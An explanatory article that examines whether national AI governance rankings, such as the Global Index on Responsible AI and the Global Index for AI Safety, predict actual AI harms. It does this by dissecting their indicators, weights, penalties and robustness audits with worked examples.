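# Do composite indices of national AI governance predict safety outcomes?

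## National AI governance indices and what it means for one to predict safety

National AI governance indices score and rank countries on how they adopt, regulate or prepare for artificial intelligence. Research institutes, think tanks and consultancies publish them, and each index reduces a country's laws, institutions and resources to a single number. Governments quote these scores, and readers can easily mistake a high score for evidence that a country is safe from harm caused by AI.

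That reading needs care because the choice of index can change which country appears to offer better protection from AI. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ranks Norway first and Singapore 40th of 135 countries. *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ranks Singapore sixth and Norway 28th of 40. Norway scores 22.8 out of 100 on the safety index, compared with 76.0 for the top-ranked United States.

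Both teams may well be right about the things they counted, but neither counted people harmed by AI. Adeleke and colleagues looked for laws, government programmes and civil-society work on subjects from children's rights to public procurement. The *Global Index for AI Safety* looked for national AI safety institutes, safety research and presence at international meetings, among other things. It listed no such institute for Norway and credited the country with one of ten international statements and meetings.

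### From raw facts to a rank

A composite index is a single score that combines many measurements, usually as a weighted average. Each measurement is an *indicator*, such as whether a country has an AI law. Related indicators often form a *pillar*, which has its own sub-score.

Suppose an institute wants to rank three invented countries, Arden, Belmar and Corvia. It picks three indicators: the number of binding AI rules in force, the number of AI safety papers per million people, and the average number of days officials take to answer a complaint about an automated decision. Adding rules to papers to days would be meaningless, so the institute first puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

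$$\text{rescaled value} = \frac{\text{value} - \text{minimum}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}} \times 100$$

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values among the countries in the ranking. The institute subtracts the result for complaint days from 100, because a high number of days is bad. It then weights binding rules at 60% and papers and complaint days at 20% each.

| Country | Binding rules | Papers per million | Days to answer | Score | Rank |
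|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 8 → 100 | 10 → 0 | 90 → 0 | 60 | 1 |
| Corvia | 5 → 50 | 34 → 80 | 60 → 50 | 56 | 2 |
| Belmar | 2 → 0 | 40 → 100 | 30 → 100 | 40 | 3 |

Corvia's score of 56 is 0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 50. Belmar has two rules but scores zero for rules, because zero on this scale only means the lowest in the group.

If the institute weights the indicators equally, Belmar scores 67, Corvia 60 and Arden 33, which reverses the ranking. The ranking also changes if the institute keeps the original weights but adds a fourth country with 14 binding rules and middling values on the other indicators. Arden's eight rules are then worth 50 instead of 100, so its score drops from 60 to 30 and it falls behind Corvia (41) and Belmar (40), even though nothing in Arden has changed.

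Publishers know about these effects and can check for them. Adeleke and colleagues use fixed bounds for their policy indicators, so adding a country to the ranking cannot shift them in this way. They also report a statistical audit that recalculated the ranking under other weights and scales. Across thirteen variants, with each country's best and worst results removed, Norway always ranked first, while China, officially 42nd, ranged from 40th to 72nd. Since Norway's lead does not depend on the arithmetic, its lower place in another index more likely reflects what each team chose to count. The audit is useful, but it only shows that a ranking holds up under different calculations, and such a ranking could still have no connection to harm.

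### Readiness, responsible AI and safety preparedness

The indices fall into three families that people often treat as interchangeable. For instance, the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) lists several indices that help governments and industry assess "where AI governance stands", while noting that some emphasise innovation and investment.

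A *readiness index* measures how able a country or government is to adopt and use AI. The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the best-known one, the Government AI Readiness Index. The 2025 edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), scores 195 countries on 69 indicators and ranks Norway tenth. Their research question is "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?", and they name national governments, UNESCO and the G20 among the index's users. Kazakhstan's AI ministry publicised the country's rise to 60th place, according to The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia's Leader in AI Readiness*. The corrected edition of January 2026, which replaced a December version with wrong scores, ranks Kazakhstan 58th.

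A *responsible-AI index* measures how far a country has laws, programmes and conditions that ought to protect people and their rights from AI harms. The main one is the Global Index on Responsible AI, which the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, produces with funding from public bodies in Canada and Britain. *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the press release for the 2026 edition, lists the index's users as policymakers, civil-society groups, international organisations, funders and researchers. *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress*, from the campaign group Media Rights Agenda, presents Nigeria's 38th place as the best on the continent, alongside a call for a stronger national framework. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) is a smaller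 index of this kind that ranks 80 countries.

A *safety-preparedness index* measures a country's institutions, rules and research for handling AI safety risks, including severe ones. The main example here is the *Global Index for AI Safety*, which the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and a research centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published in February 2025. It grew out of the same team's broader governance ranking. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) traces that ranking back to a pilot covering 14 countries. The team says the safety index is meant to help countries find their own deficiencies, not to sort them into "paragons or laggards". Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety*, however, treats the country's place as recognition of major strides in AI adoption,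 regulation and safety.

### Safety outcomes, and three kinds of validity

A *safety outcome* is whether AI caused harm or failed dangerously, as distinct from the policies meant to prevent this. For example, a government might have a policy that agencies must assess their algorithms before using them. A relevant safety outcome would be whether families lose their benefits because an algorithm wrongly flagged them for fraud.

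For a national AI policy to improve safety, someone must carry it out, and it must work. For the Global Index on Responsible AI, the Global Center on AI Governance reports evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a framework is active. Adeleke and colleagues write that the index does not directly assess whether governance measures achieve their objectives, and that it does not measure AI's actual effects on people's rights, democracy and society. Citing Norway's first place as proof of safety therefore goes beyond what they claim for the index.

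The closest thing to an outcome in Adeleke and colleagues' score is a penalty for governments that deploy AI in ways the team considers unacceptable, such as social scoring or biometric surveillance. They found such cases in 35 of the 135 countries. The penalty removes at most a tenth of a country's score and depends on cases that have become public. They acknowledge that evidence of these uses may be harder to find where civil society is weak or the state restricts information, so a country with a free press can lose points for conduct that a more secretive government would hide.

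Whether a score is good evidence about safety is a question of validity, and the word covers several different tests.

*Convergent validity* is agreement between measures that are meant to capture the same thing, such as two thermometers in one oven. Agreement is reassuring but does not prove accuracy, because two thermometers from the same faulty batch can agree and both be wrong. Norway's two ranks come from indices in different families, so the gap need not mean that either index is defective. Disagreement between indices in the same family is more of a concern. Canada, Japan and South Korea are among the top five in CAIDP's 2025 ranking, but they rank 25th, 24th and 37th in the Global Index on Responsible AI a year later.

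*Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts a later, separately measured outcome. A school's entrance exam has it if pupils with high marks go on to do well in their courses. Matching the marks pupils already had when they sat the exam doesn't show whether it forecasts anything. An AI governance index has predictive validity if countries that score well in one year go on to suffer less harm in the years after.

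*Incremental validity* is how much a score improves a prediction already based on simpler facts. If a car insurer knows a driver's age and yearly mileage, a long questionnaire about attitudes to speeding is useful only if it improves the forecast of crashes. For countries, the obvious simple fact is national income, and the indices seem to follow it closely. The *Global Index for AI Safety* finds developed countries generally better prepared, and the Global Center on AI Governance reports an average score of 55 in the Global North and 27 in the Global South. If rich countries also turn out to suffer less harm, either index would appear to predict safety, but a forecaster could make the same prediction from income alone.

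### Describing, predicting and causing

Much of the confusion about these rankings comes from running together three claims that need different evidence.

The number of books in a child's home describes the home. It may also predict how well the child reads at school, since children from homes full of books tend to read well. But this doesn't show that giving the child a crate of books would improve their reading. If these children read well because their parents read aloud to them every evening, the crate may do very little.

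The same split applies to a governance score:

- "Norway has more of the policies and conditions in this index than any other country" describes. A sceptic can check it by opening the laws and the datasets.
- "Countries with high scores in 2026 will suffer less harm from AI in 2028" predicts. Checking it means waiting, and then counting the harm with some other instrument.
- "If Kenya passes a binding AI law and its score rises, fewer Kenyans will come to harm" is causal. Checking it requires an estimate of what would have happened in Kenya without the law.

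An index score can predict safety outcomes even if nothing it measures affects them. Wealthy countries may write more AI laws and also have better courts and more capable regulators, so high scores and low harm would go together even if the AI laws did nothing. Now suppose AI laws do prevent harm, but the countries that use AI most also pass the most laws. High scores would then go with *more* harm, and a naive comparison would make effective laws look harmful. Readiness indices are especially prone to this problem because they give higher scores for adoption. Iida and colleagues note that wider and more consequential use of AI creates challenges of greater scale and severity.

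GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from the US Congress's audit office to comparing nations' strength in AI, separates *drivers*, which are actions or conditions that cause or enable an outcome, from *signals*, which show progress towards it. In its examples, which concern competitiveness, research spending is a driver and the resulting papers are a signal. The distinction matters just as much for safety. The *Global Index for AI Safety* counts safety papers and patents. If those are signals of real expertise, they may help a forecaster, but a government that paid researchers to publish more of them would raise its score without necessarily making anyone safer. The guide also sets out the primary purposes of seven existing national frameworks, and none of those purposes is to forecast harm.

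An index's weights build causal beliefs into its scores. Adeleke and colleagues give government policy 60% of the total, civil-society engagement 10% and background conditions 30%. They explain that this preserves the first edition's core assumption, that government policy and regulation are "the primary driver of responsible AI outcomes". That causal claim may be true, but it rests on the judgement of the index's own team, who divided 100 points among the pillars in an exercise for the first edition. An index that does not measure outcomes cannot show whether its weights are correct.

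### An order for judging an index

Readers can use five steps to assess what a national AI ranking implies about safety. The order matters because a failure at an early step can make the later ones pointless.

1. **Read what the score counts.** Look at the indicators and ignore the title. Look also for outcomes among the ingredients. The *Global Index for AI Safety* includes recorded AI incidents, so a match between its scores and the same incident records would partly be the index agreeing with itself. The name for this fault is *contamination*.
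2. **Choose a safety outcome.** GAO tells analysts to settle on the outcome first and pick indicators afterwards. A reader of a finished index arrives too late for that, but can still fix the outcome before looking at any results. With enough kinds of harm to choose from, one of them will line up with almost any ranking by chance.
3. **Test the link.** Compare scores with harm that came later and that someone else recorded, and see whether the score still helps once income and the amount of AI in use are in the comparison. Allow for *reporting bias* too, since some countries detect and publish far more of their harms than others.
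4. **Look for gaming**, which means raising a score without improving the thing it ought to measure. A ministry can publish a strategy that nobody carries out. Iida and colleagues invite governments to send in evidence for the next edition, which helps to fill gaps in the public record and also lets a government choose what to show.
5. **Decide how much weight the score deserves in a forecast.** An index that has never faced the third step can still tell a forecaster which countries have AI laws and which have safety institutes. It should move an estimate of future harm only as far as there is separate reason to think that those laws and institutes work.

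## What readiness and responsible-AI scores are made of

The first of the five steps, working out what a score counts, is mostly routine. A reader can use the table of results, the list of indicators and the scoring rules to trace a country's total back to the facts that researchers recorded.

Those facts come in four kinds: rules, capacity, practice and outcomes. For the government that requires agencies to assess their algorithms before using them, the rule is the written policy (*de jure*). Capacity is whether the agencies employ anyone who can do an assessment, and practice is whether they actually do the assessments (*de facto*). The outcome is whether an algorithm still cuts families off from benefits they were owed. A score made of rules, capacity and practice predicts safety only as far as those three reduce the number of families wrongly cut off.

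### Readiness indices mostly count capacity

Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) sort the 69 indicators of the Government AI Readiness Index into 14 dimensions and six pillars. Most pillars mix several kinds of evidence, so the last column lists only the main ones.

| Pillar | What a high score should mean | Main kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | The government has a clear national AI policy, puts resources behind it and cooperates internationally | Paper, capacity |
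| Governance | It promotes principles that protect rights, including in its own agencies | Paper, practice |
| AI Infrastructure | The country has enough computing power and good data | Capacity |
| Public Sector Adoption | The government tests AI and expands what works | Practice |
| Development and Diffusion | The country has a mature AI industry and enough skilled people | Capacity |
| Resilience | The government manages the strains of wide AI use and watches for new security risks | Capacity, practice |

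Scores on three of these pillars (AI Infrastructure, Public Sector Adoption, and Development and Diffusion) rise when a country builds or uses more AI. Public Sector Adoption therefore reflects practice at using AI rather than at preventing harm. The Governance and Resilience pillars are the most closely related to safety.

Iida and colleagues say they kept "a strong focus on measuring positive outcomes of AI", and that their measures also capture whether countries achieve those outcomes while upholding rights and protecting national security. But these outcomes are benefits to the public. A country could benefit greatly from AI in its hospitals and still have many wrongful arrests caused by face recognition.

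The pillars also rest on what the team calls a theory of change, an account of how government action leads to public benefit. In this account, a government with policy capacity sets rules and secures infrastructure, which lets it support the use of AI in public services and across the economy while building resilience against the side effects. The account is plausible, but the pillar scores cannot show that it is true because each measures a single stage, not whether one stage leads to the next.

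Earlier editions assessed how ready a government was to use AI in public services, while the 2025 edition assesses more broadly its readiness to use AI to benefit the public. A country's change in rank between 2024 and 2025 therefore reflects both real change and the change in what is assessed. Much of the ranking also depends on what outsiders can see. Iida and colleagues rank China eighth but write that a complete picture would probably put it higher, because limited transparency hides government projects and deployment data from them.

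*Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index as an index of preparedness for *adopting* AI, across areas such as digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation, economic integration and regulation. It is therefore a readiness index, mostly about capacity, with some policy on paper under regulation. Its name can be misread, because the index is about how well an economy could take up AI rather than how well a country could handle an AI disaster.

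Two other indices start from agreed principles and measure how far countries have followed them. The OECD.AI Index tracks progress on the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries that also produces the index. Adeleke and colleagues list its subjects as policy environments, infrastructure, research, jobs and skills, and international cooperation, so it covers both written policy and capacity. The Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index, the Center for AI and Digital Policy's 80-country ranking, examines whether national policies and practices fit democratic values and international frameworks. It focuses more on rights than the OECD's index does. How well a country follows these principles is only indirect evidence of how well it prevents the harms they target.

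### How the Global Index on Responsible AI divides its points

The Global Index on Responsible AI publishes its scoring rules and enough results for readers to redo the calculations. The survey evidence for the 2026 scores runs from November 2023 to September 2025, so a fair test of whether those scores predict harm should count only harm from October 2025 onwards. The index's team warns against comparing overall scores with those in the 2024 edition because the method has changed.

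The index places each of 37 indicators in one cell of a grid. The rows are five themes, or dimensions, which cover inclusion, ethics and the environment, work and skills, safety, and the government's own use of AI. The columns are the three pillars: AI Policy, civil-society engagement, and Enabling Conditions, which are background facts about a country such as the rule of law. The 38th indicator is a penalty for unacceptable government uses of AI, which is subtracted from the score at the end.

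Each dimension counts for a fifth of the raw score, meaning the score before the penalty. Within a dimension the pillars count for 60%, 10% and 30%, and the indicators in a cell share its weight equally. The effective weight of an indicator is therefore

$$\text{effective weight} = \frac{1}{5} \times \text{pillar weight} \times \frac{1}{\text{indicators in the cell}}$$

The formula gives these weights, with the number of indicators in each cell in brackets:

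| Dimension | Each policy indicator | Civil-society indicator | Each background indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion and Diversity | 4% (3) | 2% (1) | 2% (3) |
| Ethics and Sustainability | 3% (4) | 2% (1) | 3% (2) |
| Labour and Skills | 4% (3) | 2% (1) | 3% (2) |
| Trust and Safety | 3% (4) | 2% (1) | 1.2% (5) |
| AI Use in Public Service | 4% (3) | 2% (1) | 2% (3) |

The Safety and Security policy indicator is one of four indicators in its cell, so its weight is 0.2 × 0.6 × 1/4, or 3%. The share of a country's electricity from low-carbon sources is one of two in its cell, so its weight is also 3% (0.2 × 0.3 × 1/2). Policy on AI literacy has a weight of 4%.

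Low-carbon electricity counts as much as AI safety policy because it shares its cell of the grid with only one other indicator, not because the team judged the two equally important. It has a reasonable claim to a place in the index, since Adeleke and colleagues take their idea of responsible AI from a UNESCO recommendation that includes sustainability. But using the total to forecast accidents or rights violations is a problem, because it treats a country's hydroelectric power as evidence of safer AI.

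### Twenty-two points for each policy topic

AI Policy covers 17 topics, from children's rights to public procurement, and a country can earn up to 22 points on each. Up to 16 points come from frameworks, which are laws, policies, strategies, guidelines and similar documents. Up to 6 come from initiatives, which are government actions such as running a programme or setting up an advisory group. Dividing the points by 22 and multiplying by 100 gives the indicator's score.

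The type of document matters most. A binding law earns 12 points, a guideline 7 and a draft 1. Policies, strategies and white papers fall between the law and the guideline. Where the rules score binding and non-binding documents of the same type differently, the difference is one point.

Four other features can add up to one point each:

- The document applies across sectors instead of to one industry.
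- The government consulted outside groups on it.
- The document provides for its own implementation. For a law, this is the average of two yes-or-no answers, on whether it names an implementing body and whether it provides for monitoring. Policies and strategies also need a plan and a budget.
- The document covers the themes that the team lists for the topic.

Each initiative earns 2 points, for up to three initiatives per framework, and only the framework with the most initiatives counts. A government can also earn these points for work on a topic where it has no framework.

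Suppose Arden, one of the invented countries from earlier, is working on AI safety and security. Its documents apply to every sector and to both government and companies, and they cover every theme. Arden consulted widely on its law, which has no exemption for defence. Its score on the indicator then depends on how far it has got:

| What Arden has | Framework points | Initiative points | Indicator score |
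|---|---|---|---|
| A draft law | 3 | 0 | 14 |
| No document, but three active programmes | 0 | 6 | 27 |
| A guideline | 9 | 0 | 41 |
| A binding law with no implementing body or monitoring | 15 | 0 | 68 |
| The same law with both | 16 | 0 | 73 |
| The law with neither, plus three training courses | 15 | 6 | 95 |

Giving the law an enforcement body and a way to monitor it adds 1 point out of 22, which raises the indicator by 4.5 points out of 100 and Arden's overall raw score by 0.14. If the body then starts work, researchers can record it as an initiative for another 2 points, but a training course on the same topic would also earn 2 points.

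A law that nobody has acted on can therefore score 73, while three working programmes without a document behind them score 27. One argument for this weighting is that people can enforce a law in court, while a programme can end with the next budget. Adeleke and colleagues call training courses and workshops short-term and no substitute for lasting institutions. They found such courses in 70 countries, independent oversight bodies in 28 and monitoring systems in 22. Yet each earns the same 2 points, so the total does not reflect a distinction that the team considers important.

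Some of the detailed scoring rules have odd effects. An exemption for defence and security multiplies the framework score by 0.9. That would take 1.6 points off Arden's complete law, more than it would lose by having no implementing body and no monitoring. If researchers record two frameworks on a topic, the score is their average, because the team assumes that the two complement each other. Adding a 9-point guideline to Arden's 16-point law would therefore lower the score to 12.5. But if the law covered only government bodies, adding the same guideline would raise the score. A single framework with partial reach gets half marks, so the law alone would score 8 points, whereas the halving no longer applies once there are two frameworks.

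Decisions about what counts as a national law matter far more than these details. Adeleke and colleagues count the EU's AI Act, its Digital Services Act for online platforms and its data-protection regulation as binding frameworks for member states on ten of the 17 topics. Those ten topics carry 33% of the raw score, so the 12 points for a binding law can raise a member state's score by up to 18 points out of 100. The team says these regulations explain much of EU countries' strong performance.

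Counting EU regulations in national scores makes sense because they bind companies in countries such as Latvia and Portugal. But 21 countries therefore share a large part of their scores, and a component that barely varies among them cannot explain why one suffers more harm than another. Differences in this part of the score come mostly from initiatives, which the team counts only at national level, and from any national laws that researchers recorded alongside the EU's.

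### How much is paper and how much is practice

With the points for each topic known, the whole raw score divides up as follows:

- Documents supply up to 44 points out of 100. The kind of document accounts for 33 of those. Provisions for implementation account for less than 3 across all 17 topics.
- Government initiatives supply up to 16.
- Civil-society engagement supplies up to 10.
- Background conditions supply up to 30.

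The civil-society engagement indicators mostly measure practice, but by campaigners, unions and research groups rather than governments. In four of the five dimensions, researchers record up to six initiatives by such groups and score each one by the share of the dimension's topics it touches on. An initiative that touches on three of four topics scores 0.75. If researchers find no others in the country, the score is reduced to a quarter of that. The reduction no longer applies once they find four. In the fifth dimension, the indicator measures whether the government gives civil-society groups a way to take part in AI policy. None of these scores depends on whether a campaign changed anything.

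The index covers a good deal of practice, and the Global Center on AI Governance rightly points in its press release to a stronger distinction between having a framework and implementing it. But the index treats the existence of an activity as evidence of implementation, so a regulator would earn the same points whether it investigated every complaint or answered none.

### Older indices inside the new one

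All 15 background indicators come from other organisations, four of which were scoring countries well before anyone ranked AI governance. The World Bank rates how well governments work in its Worldwide Governance Indicators. The World Justice Project publishes a Rule of Law Index. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), an academic project, measures democracy. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, publishes the *Global Cybersecurity Index*, which starts from information that countries submit about themselves and that the ITU says has been independently verified.

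| Supplier | What the index takes from it | Share of raw score |
|---|---|---|
| World Justice Project | Labour rights; access to laws and public information | 5% |
| V-Dem | Egalitarian democracy; civil society's power to hold government to account | 4% |
| Worldwide Governance Indicators | Rule of law | 3% |
| Global Cybersecurity Index | Cybersecurity | 1.2% |

Together these four make up 13.2% of the raw score, more than the four policy indicators in Trust and Safety combined. The rest of the background pillar includes phone affordability, the gender gap in mobile internet use and the Global Peace Index. Several of these indicators are outcomes in a loose sense, such as how peaceful a country is, but none measures harm from AI.

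Background conditions decide first place. From Adeleke and colleagues' country table, Norway's score is

$$0.6 \times 71.2 + 0.1 \times 42.9 + 0.3 \times 94.1 = 75.3$$

Italy, in second place, scores higher than Norway on policy (73.9) and civil society (51.7). Norway leads because its background score is 94.1, compared with Italy's 77.3. (The report's figure of 75.26 for Norway fits these pillar scores, but the press release's 74.66 does not.) Norway therefore tops a ranking of responsible AI because of general good government and similar advantages, many of which it had before modern AI existed.

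Near the bottom of the table, the background pillar supplies nearly all of a country's score. Saint Lucia scores 16.46, and 16.1 of those points come from background conditions. Its AI Policy score of 0.61 is what a country would get for one initiative on one topic in a dimension with three topics. Kosovo scores zero for AI policy but still ranks 103rd with 18.59 points, one place above Tajikistan, whose policy score is 10.56. Kosovo also had no data for seven of the 15 background indicators. The team usually fills such gaps with the average for countries in the same region and income group, so part of Kosovo's score is based on other countries' data.

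The pattern in these extreme cases also holds on average. AI Policy has 60% of the weight but supplies less than half of the average raw score across all the countries (about 17 of 36 points). Most governments have done little on most of the topics, while even countries with no AI policy have some rule of law and some access to affordable phones.

If countries with high scores suffer less harm, the reason may be the courts and free press that V-Dem and the World Justice Project already measured, rather than AI policy. The index reports its AI Policy pillar separately for every country, so a researcher can test that pillar alone and treat the rule of law as a rival explanation. A researcher who tests only the total score cannot separate the two. Labour-rights violations from the World Justice Project would also be unsuitable as the outcome, because the score already includes World Justice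 Project data.

### The penalty for unacceptable uses

The last step reduces the raw score according to how many kinds of unacceptable AI use researchers documented in a country's government. One kind lowers the score by 4%, two by 7%, three by 9%, and four or more by 10%. The kinds include mass biometric surveillance, misuse in policing, social scoring, AI weapons and discriminatory public services. Researchers could record only one case of each kind, so a government with one face-recognition system in one city gets the same reduction as a government with cameras on every street.

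The penalty, which affects 35 countries, changes the top of the ranking. Without it, the Netherlands would lead with 77.2 points, followed by France with 75.6 and then Norway. The maximum penalty of 10% lowers the Dutch score to 69.5, which puts the country fifth. Dimension scores exclude the penalty, so the Netherlands still has the highest Trust and Safety score of all 135 countries, 83.7. A reader who looked only at that score would think the Netherlands was the safest country and miss its penalty.

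The Dutch penalty may partly reflect openness. The Netherlands' public register of government algorithms and binding law on open government earn it credit for disclosure, but they may also make misuse easier to find.

Because the penalty is a percentage, countries with higher scores lose more points. Israel and Belarus each lose 9% for three kinds of use, which is 4.3 points for Israel but only 1.5 for Belarus, whose score was 17.2 before the penalty. The first kind of use also carries a larger penalty than the second, and the fourth adds just one percentage point. Adeleke and colleagues accept that the penalty may not capture how severe or widespread the misuse is, and that a country engaged in serious violations can still score fairly well. Their researchers checked whether a government had deployed such systems but did not assess how badly people suffered from them.

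### What the audit varied and what it held fixed

Adeleke and colleagues call the statistical audit of the ranking a pre-audit. The auditors used an adapted tool from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and recalculated the ranking in 47 ways. Forty-two of these combine one of seven methods of putting indicators on a common scale with one of three sets of weights and one of two kinds of average. The other five use countries' ranks or head-to-head comparisons.

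Ordinary and geometric averages treat countries with uneven scores differently. A country with 90 on one pillar and 10 on another has an ordinary average of 50, because the high score offsets the low one. A geometric average multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, which gives 30. Because the data contain many zeros, the audit adds 50 to each score before multiplying and subtracts it afterwards, which raises the result to 42. Even with this adjustment, using geometric averages changed the ranking more than any other choice, especially when combined with equal pillar weights.

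The published rank intervals come from the milder variants, the 15 that use ordinary averages and simple linear scales, minus each country's best and worst result. Some of the ranges are narrow and some are not:

| Country | Official rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| Singapore | 40 | 38–51 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26–49 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |

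China and Ukraine show where the wide ranges come from. China scores 50.9 for AI policy, 33.3 for civil society and 48.5 for background conditions, while Ukraine scores 33.1, 66.8 and 62.8. With the official weights and the penalty, China's overall score is 43.6 and Ukraine's is 42.2. If all three pillars counted equally, Ukraine would score 50.4 and China 39.8. Whether China or Ukraine governs AI more responsibly depends on how much a written policy should count relative to an active civil society, which can't be determined statistically.

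The intervals indicate how reliable a gap in the ranking is. The ranges for the United States and China do not overlap, so the United States can reasonably be said to do better on this index. The order of Singapore and China is much less certain. With linear methods, about a third of countries moved more than ten places. Missing data also affects a few ranks. Antigua and Barbuda and Palestine each moved ten or more places when the auditors recalculated the ranking without filling in missing values.

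The audit also removed one indicator at a time. Removing low-carbon electricity had the largest effect, but it shifted the 135 countries by only 34 places in total, so no single indicator drives the ranking. Still, it is a little odd that the most influential indicator in an index of responsible AI has nothing to do with AI.

Adeleke and colleagues conclude from the pre-audit that the index is reliable, which is fair in the statistical sense, at least for countries near the top and bottom. But the audit held some important choices fixed. Every variant started from the same points for each topic, so none tested the effect of giving a law 6 points instead of 12, or of counting an active regulator for more than a workshop. Every variant also kept the penalty, although Norway's first place depends on it.

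All 47 variants also used the same evidence. If a researcher missed a law, or recorded one that nobody enforces, the mistake went into every variant, so comparing the variants could not reveal it.

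## What safety-preparedness scores are made of, and whether the indices agree

The evidence behind the *Global Index for AI Safety* is fairly easy to check because an appendix lists the institutions, laws and guidelines counted for each country, with a link for each.

The top scores are 76.0 for the United States, 74.6 for the United Kingdom, 72.7 for China and 70.3 for South Korea. Only 12 points separate Argentina in 13th place from Peru in 40th, so one extra entry in the appendix can move a country up past a dozen others.

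### The six pillars

| Pillar | What the team counts |
|---|---|
| Governance environment | The ITU's cybersecurity scores; recorded AI incidents |
| National institutions | AI safety institutes, networks, labs and consortiums |
| Governance instruments | Laws and regulations; technical and policy frameworks |
| Research | Papers and patents that match safety keywords |
| International participation | Ten international statements and meetings |
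| Existential safety | Government strategies (60%); grades for AI companies (40%) |

The team built the safety index on the framework of its broader AGILE Index, which gives every pillar equal weight. The estimates below assume the safety index does the same, which would make each pillar worth 16.7 points out of 100.

The team describes the third pillar as a measure of how complete and effective a country's laws and tools are, but the appendix shows only which documents exist. No indicator covers whether an institute has tested a model or a regulator has enforced a rule, so the score contains almost no evidence of what institutes and regulators do. Recorded incidents, which lower a country's score, are the only component that resembles an outcome.

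### A police unit and a bill about hackers

Nine countries have an institution on the list. Eight of them take the top eight places in the ranking. The other is Argentina, whose institution is an "Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security". Argentina took part in none of the ten international statements and meetings, and the appendix lists no law or framework for it.

Argentina's Security Ministry created this unit in mid-2024 for police work. Its tasks include predicting crimes from past data, patrolling social media and running face recognition on security-camera footage. The index links to a government notice about new tools against cybercrime. The unit uses AI to pursue criminals, which is a different job from checking whether AI systems are safe.

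Argentina scores 27.9 points. If a listed institution earns full marks in its pillar, Argentina would score about 11 without the unit and rank last. The same unit could lower Argentina's score in the Global Index on Responsible AI, because that index penalizes unacceptable uses.

Language may partly explain this, since the Spanish word *seguridad* and the Chinese word *anquan* both mean safety as well as security, and the index's team works in Beijing. The index's list of laws also mixes safety with security. Fourteen countries have a law on the list, and none of those laws is an AI law by its title. The American entry is S.754, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, a 2015 Senate bill on how companies and the government share information about hacking threats. China's entry is its Cybersecurity Law, and Saudi Arabia's is its Anti-Cyber Crime Law.

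The team acknowledges that most of these laws focus on cybersecurity and information security, and that few address AI safety. There is a case for counting them, since thieves can steal AI models and hackers can turn AI systems against their users. But a law about sharing threat reports shows little about how the United States would handle a dangerous AI failure that didn't involve hacking.

The list covers even cybersecurity laws unevenly. Germany gets credit for a national IT security act, while Italy and Spain have no entry, although EU cybersecurity law applies in all three. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force six months before the index came out, is not listed for any member state. The team mentions the European Commission's AI Office as a safety institution but does not list it for any member state either.

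The main text lists New Zealand among nine countries with both a law and a framework, but the appendix lists only a framework for New Zealand and lists both for Singapore. If the scores follow the main text, up to 8 of New Zealand's 25.9 points may come from a law that the appendix does not list.

### Papers, signatures and company grades

For the research pillar, the team compiled safety keywords with help from the *International AI Safety Report* and an AI model, DeepSeek-R1, then searched for them in a database of computer science publications. China and the United States each produced about 28% of the papers it found from the 40 countries. The share of a country's AI papers that concern safety is highest in Singapore, followed by Saudi Arabia.

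In Saudi Arabia, 8.3% of AI papers deal with safety. Economy Middle East misreported this as the kingdom contributing 8.3% of all AI safety research published globally. The country's 217 papers are about 0.7% of the total for the 40 countries.

International participation covers government declarations, company commitments and meetings of scientists. Ten countries, including Norway and Russia, get credit here only for the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in 2023. Individual researchers and executives signed that statement, so the credit reflects their concern about AI rather than any preparation by their governments.

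The last pillar concerns existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. The team looked for a government strategy on this risk and marked all 40 governments "absent". That removes 60% of the pillar for everyone. The other 40% comes from grades that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks, gave companies in 2024 for their existential-safety strategies:

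| Country | Company grades |
|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic D+, OpenAI D−, xAI F, Meta F |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind D |
| China | Zhipu AI F |

The remaining 37 countries have no graded company and presumably score zero, so Britain gains points over Norway for being home to a company with a D. This is hard to defend as a measure of national preparedness, because the D reflects the company's poor planning for dangers its own work might create, and Norway has no such company.

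The grades add few points to a country's overall score, but they can still matter. On the Institute's scale, a D is worth 1.0 out of 4.3. If the index converts grades proportionally, Britain gains 1.6 points overall. The United States gains 0.8 points if the team averaged the four American grades, or 2.0 if it used the best one. The 1.2-point gap between those two methods is almost as large as the United States' entire 1.4-point lead over Britain.

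Newer grades would change little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

### The parent index and how China overtook the United States

The AGILE Index covers the same 40 countries with 43 indicators in four pillars: AI Development Level, AI Governance Environment, AI Governance Instruments, and AI Governance Effectiveness. It rests on the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development", but its total score averages the two instead of comparing them. A country can therefore raise its score by building more data centres or attracting more private investment in AI.

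In the fourth pillar, Zeng and colleagues use "effectiveness" to cover things like public trust in AI, the share of women among AI researchers, the number of popular open models, and research output on governance. They identify governance papers by words such as "transparency" and "privacy" in the title. None of these indicators measures whether governance reduces AI accidents.

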